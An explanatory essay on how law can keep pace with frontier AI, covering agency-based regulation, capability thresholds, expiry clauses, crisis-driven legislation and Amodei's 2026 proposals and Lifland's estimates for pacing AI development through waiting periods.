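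Mistakes in a constitution last longer than mistakes in ordinary laws. The American states ratified a ban on alcohol in thirteen months, but repealed it only in 1933, after nearly fourteen years of bootlegging and corruption.

Statutes seem easier to fix, since the EU amended the AI Act in about eight months. Most of the changes loosened it, and one, an exemption for machinery, followed lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. A change that industry had opposed might have taken longer. But the same package also tightened the law by adding the ban on AI-generated intimate images.

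### Laws that can keep up

Legislators can save time by leaving details to an agency. Amodei would base this agency on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. His law would name four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The agency, or private testers it licensed, would assess the most capable AI models, and the government could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. Congress would not have to vote again whenever the tests changed.

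Agencies can be slow as well. The EU left much of the detail of its high-risk rules to standards bodies, and it postponed the rules partly because those bodies were late. Outsourcing an agency's work is also risky. The aviation agency let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An agency with wide discretion over releases could also favour particular companies, which is why Amodei would let it block releases only over the four risks.

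A law's duties can instead apply only once models reach a certain level of ability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes blocking models that pass set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An agency such as the American testing centre would set the thresholds, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that the essay suggests no values for them. Legislators could pass such a law without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. If the expert panel is right about 2050, the strictest duties could go unused for decades with little harm.

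Somebody still has to measure the ability, and METR's trouble with long tasks shows that a test can fail just as models become capable enough to worry about. Tests can also be too infrequent. With time horizons doubling every four months, a regulator that tested once a year could find that models had reached nearly eight times its threshold. It would do better to test each new model before the developer used it internally. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, doubts that officials can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He would still rather have the government make them than the companies (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

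Expiry dates make a legislature revisit a rule, but they do not ensure that it keeps good rules and drops bad ones. The Patriot Act of 2001 set sixteen surveillance powers to expire, and Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. The 1994 federal ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it.

A disaster can greatly speed up legislation. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September, and many members of Congress had voted on it without time to read it. The American drug law of 1938 is a better precedent. In the autumn of 1937, a company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. By the following June, Congress had required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe. It had a bill to work from because reformers had been promoting one since 1933. People who want good AI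 law after a crisis should also draft it beforehand. But this route requires a disaster bad enough to move legislators, which the Hugging Face breach was not, and small enough to recover from.

### Slowing development to gain time

If law cannot speed up enough, AI development could slow down. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed the breach, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that they wanted the means to slow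 down later, not a slowdown now.

By September Amodei wanted the slowdown itself. He argued that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on making AI systems behave as intended. A slower pace would also give the public more time to deliberate. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

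His November proposals would gain much less than a year. He suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that applying this wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, delaying automated research by a year would require a wait of about fifteen months.

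Anthropic's voluntary steps are smaller still. It has promised to try a 14-day wait, which Lifland thinks would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if it continued throughout. It also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, which he estimates delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days wholly inadequate. On his optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous systems, the waits would total twelve weeks.

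Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead and partly because delay also harms people; his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

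Slowing AI to give legislators time would itself require a law if the waiting period is to bind every developer. Companies could agree on one sooner, but Amodei says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Congress could help with a short exemption from competition law for safety agreements, which should be easier to pass than a full frontier AI law. Voters have taken a cruder approach by restricting data centres. Crowell & Moring counts more than 40 ballot measures of this kind that passed in 2026, though developers can build elsewhere.

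A delay helps a legislature most when it already has a bill. Five extra months might be enough for Congress to pass a finished bill, but at the end of November Trahan had still not released the full text of her revised FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast.
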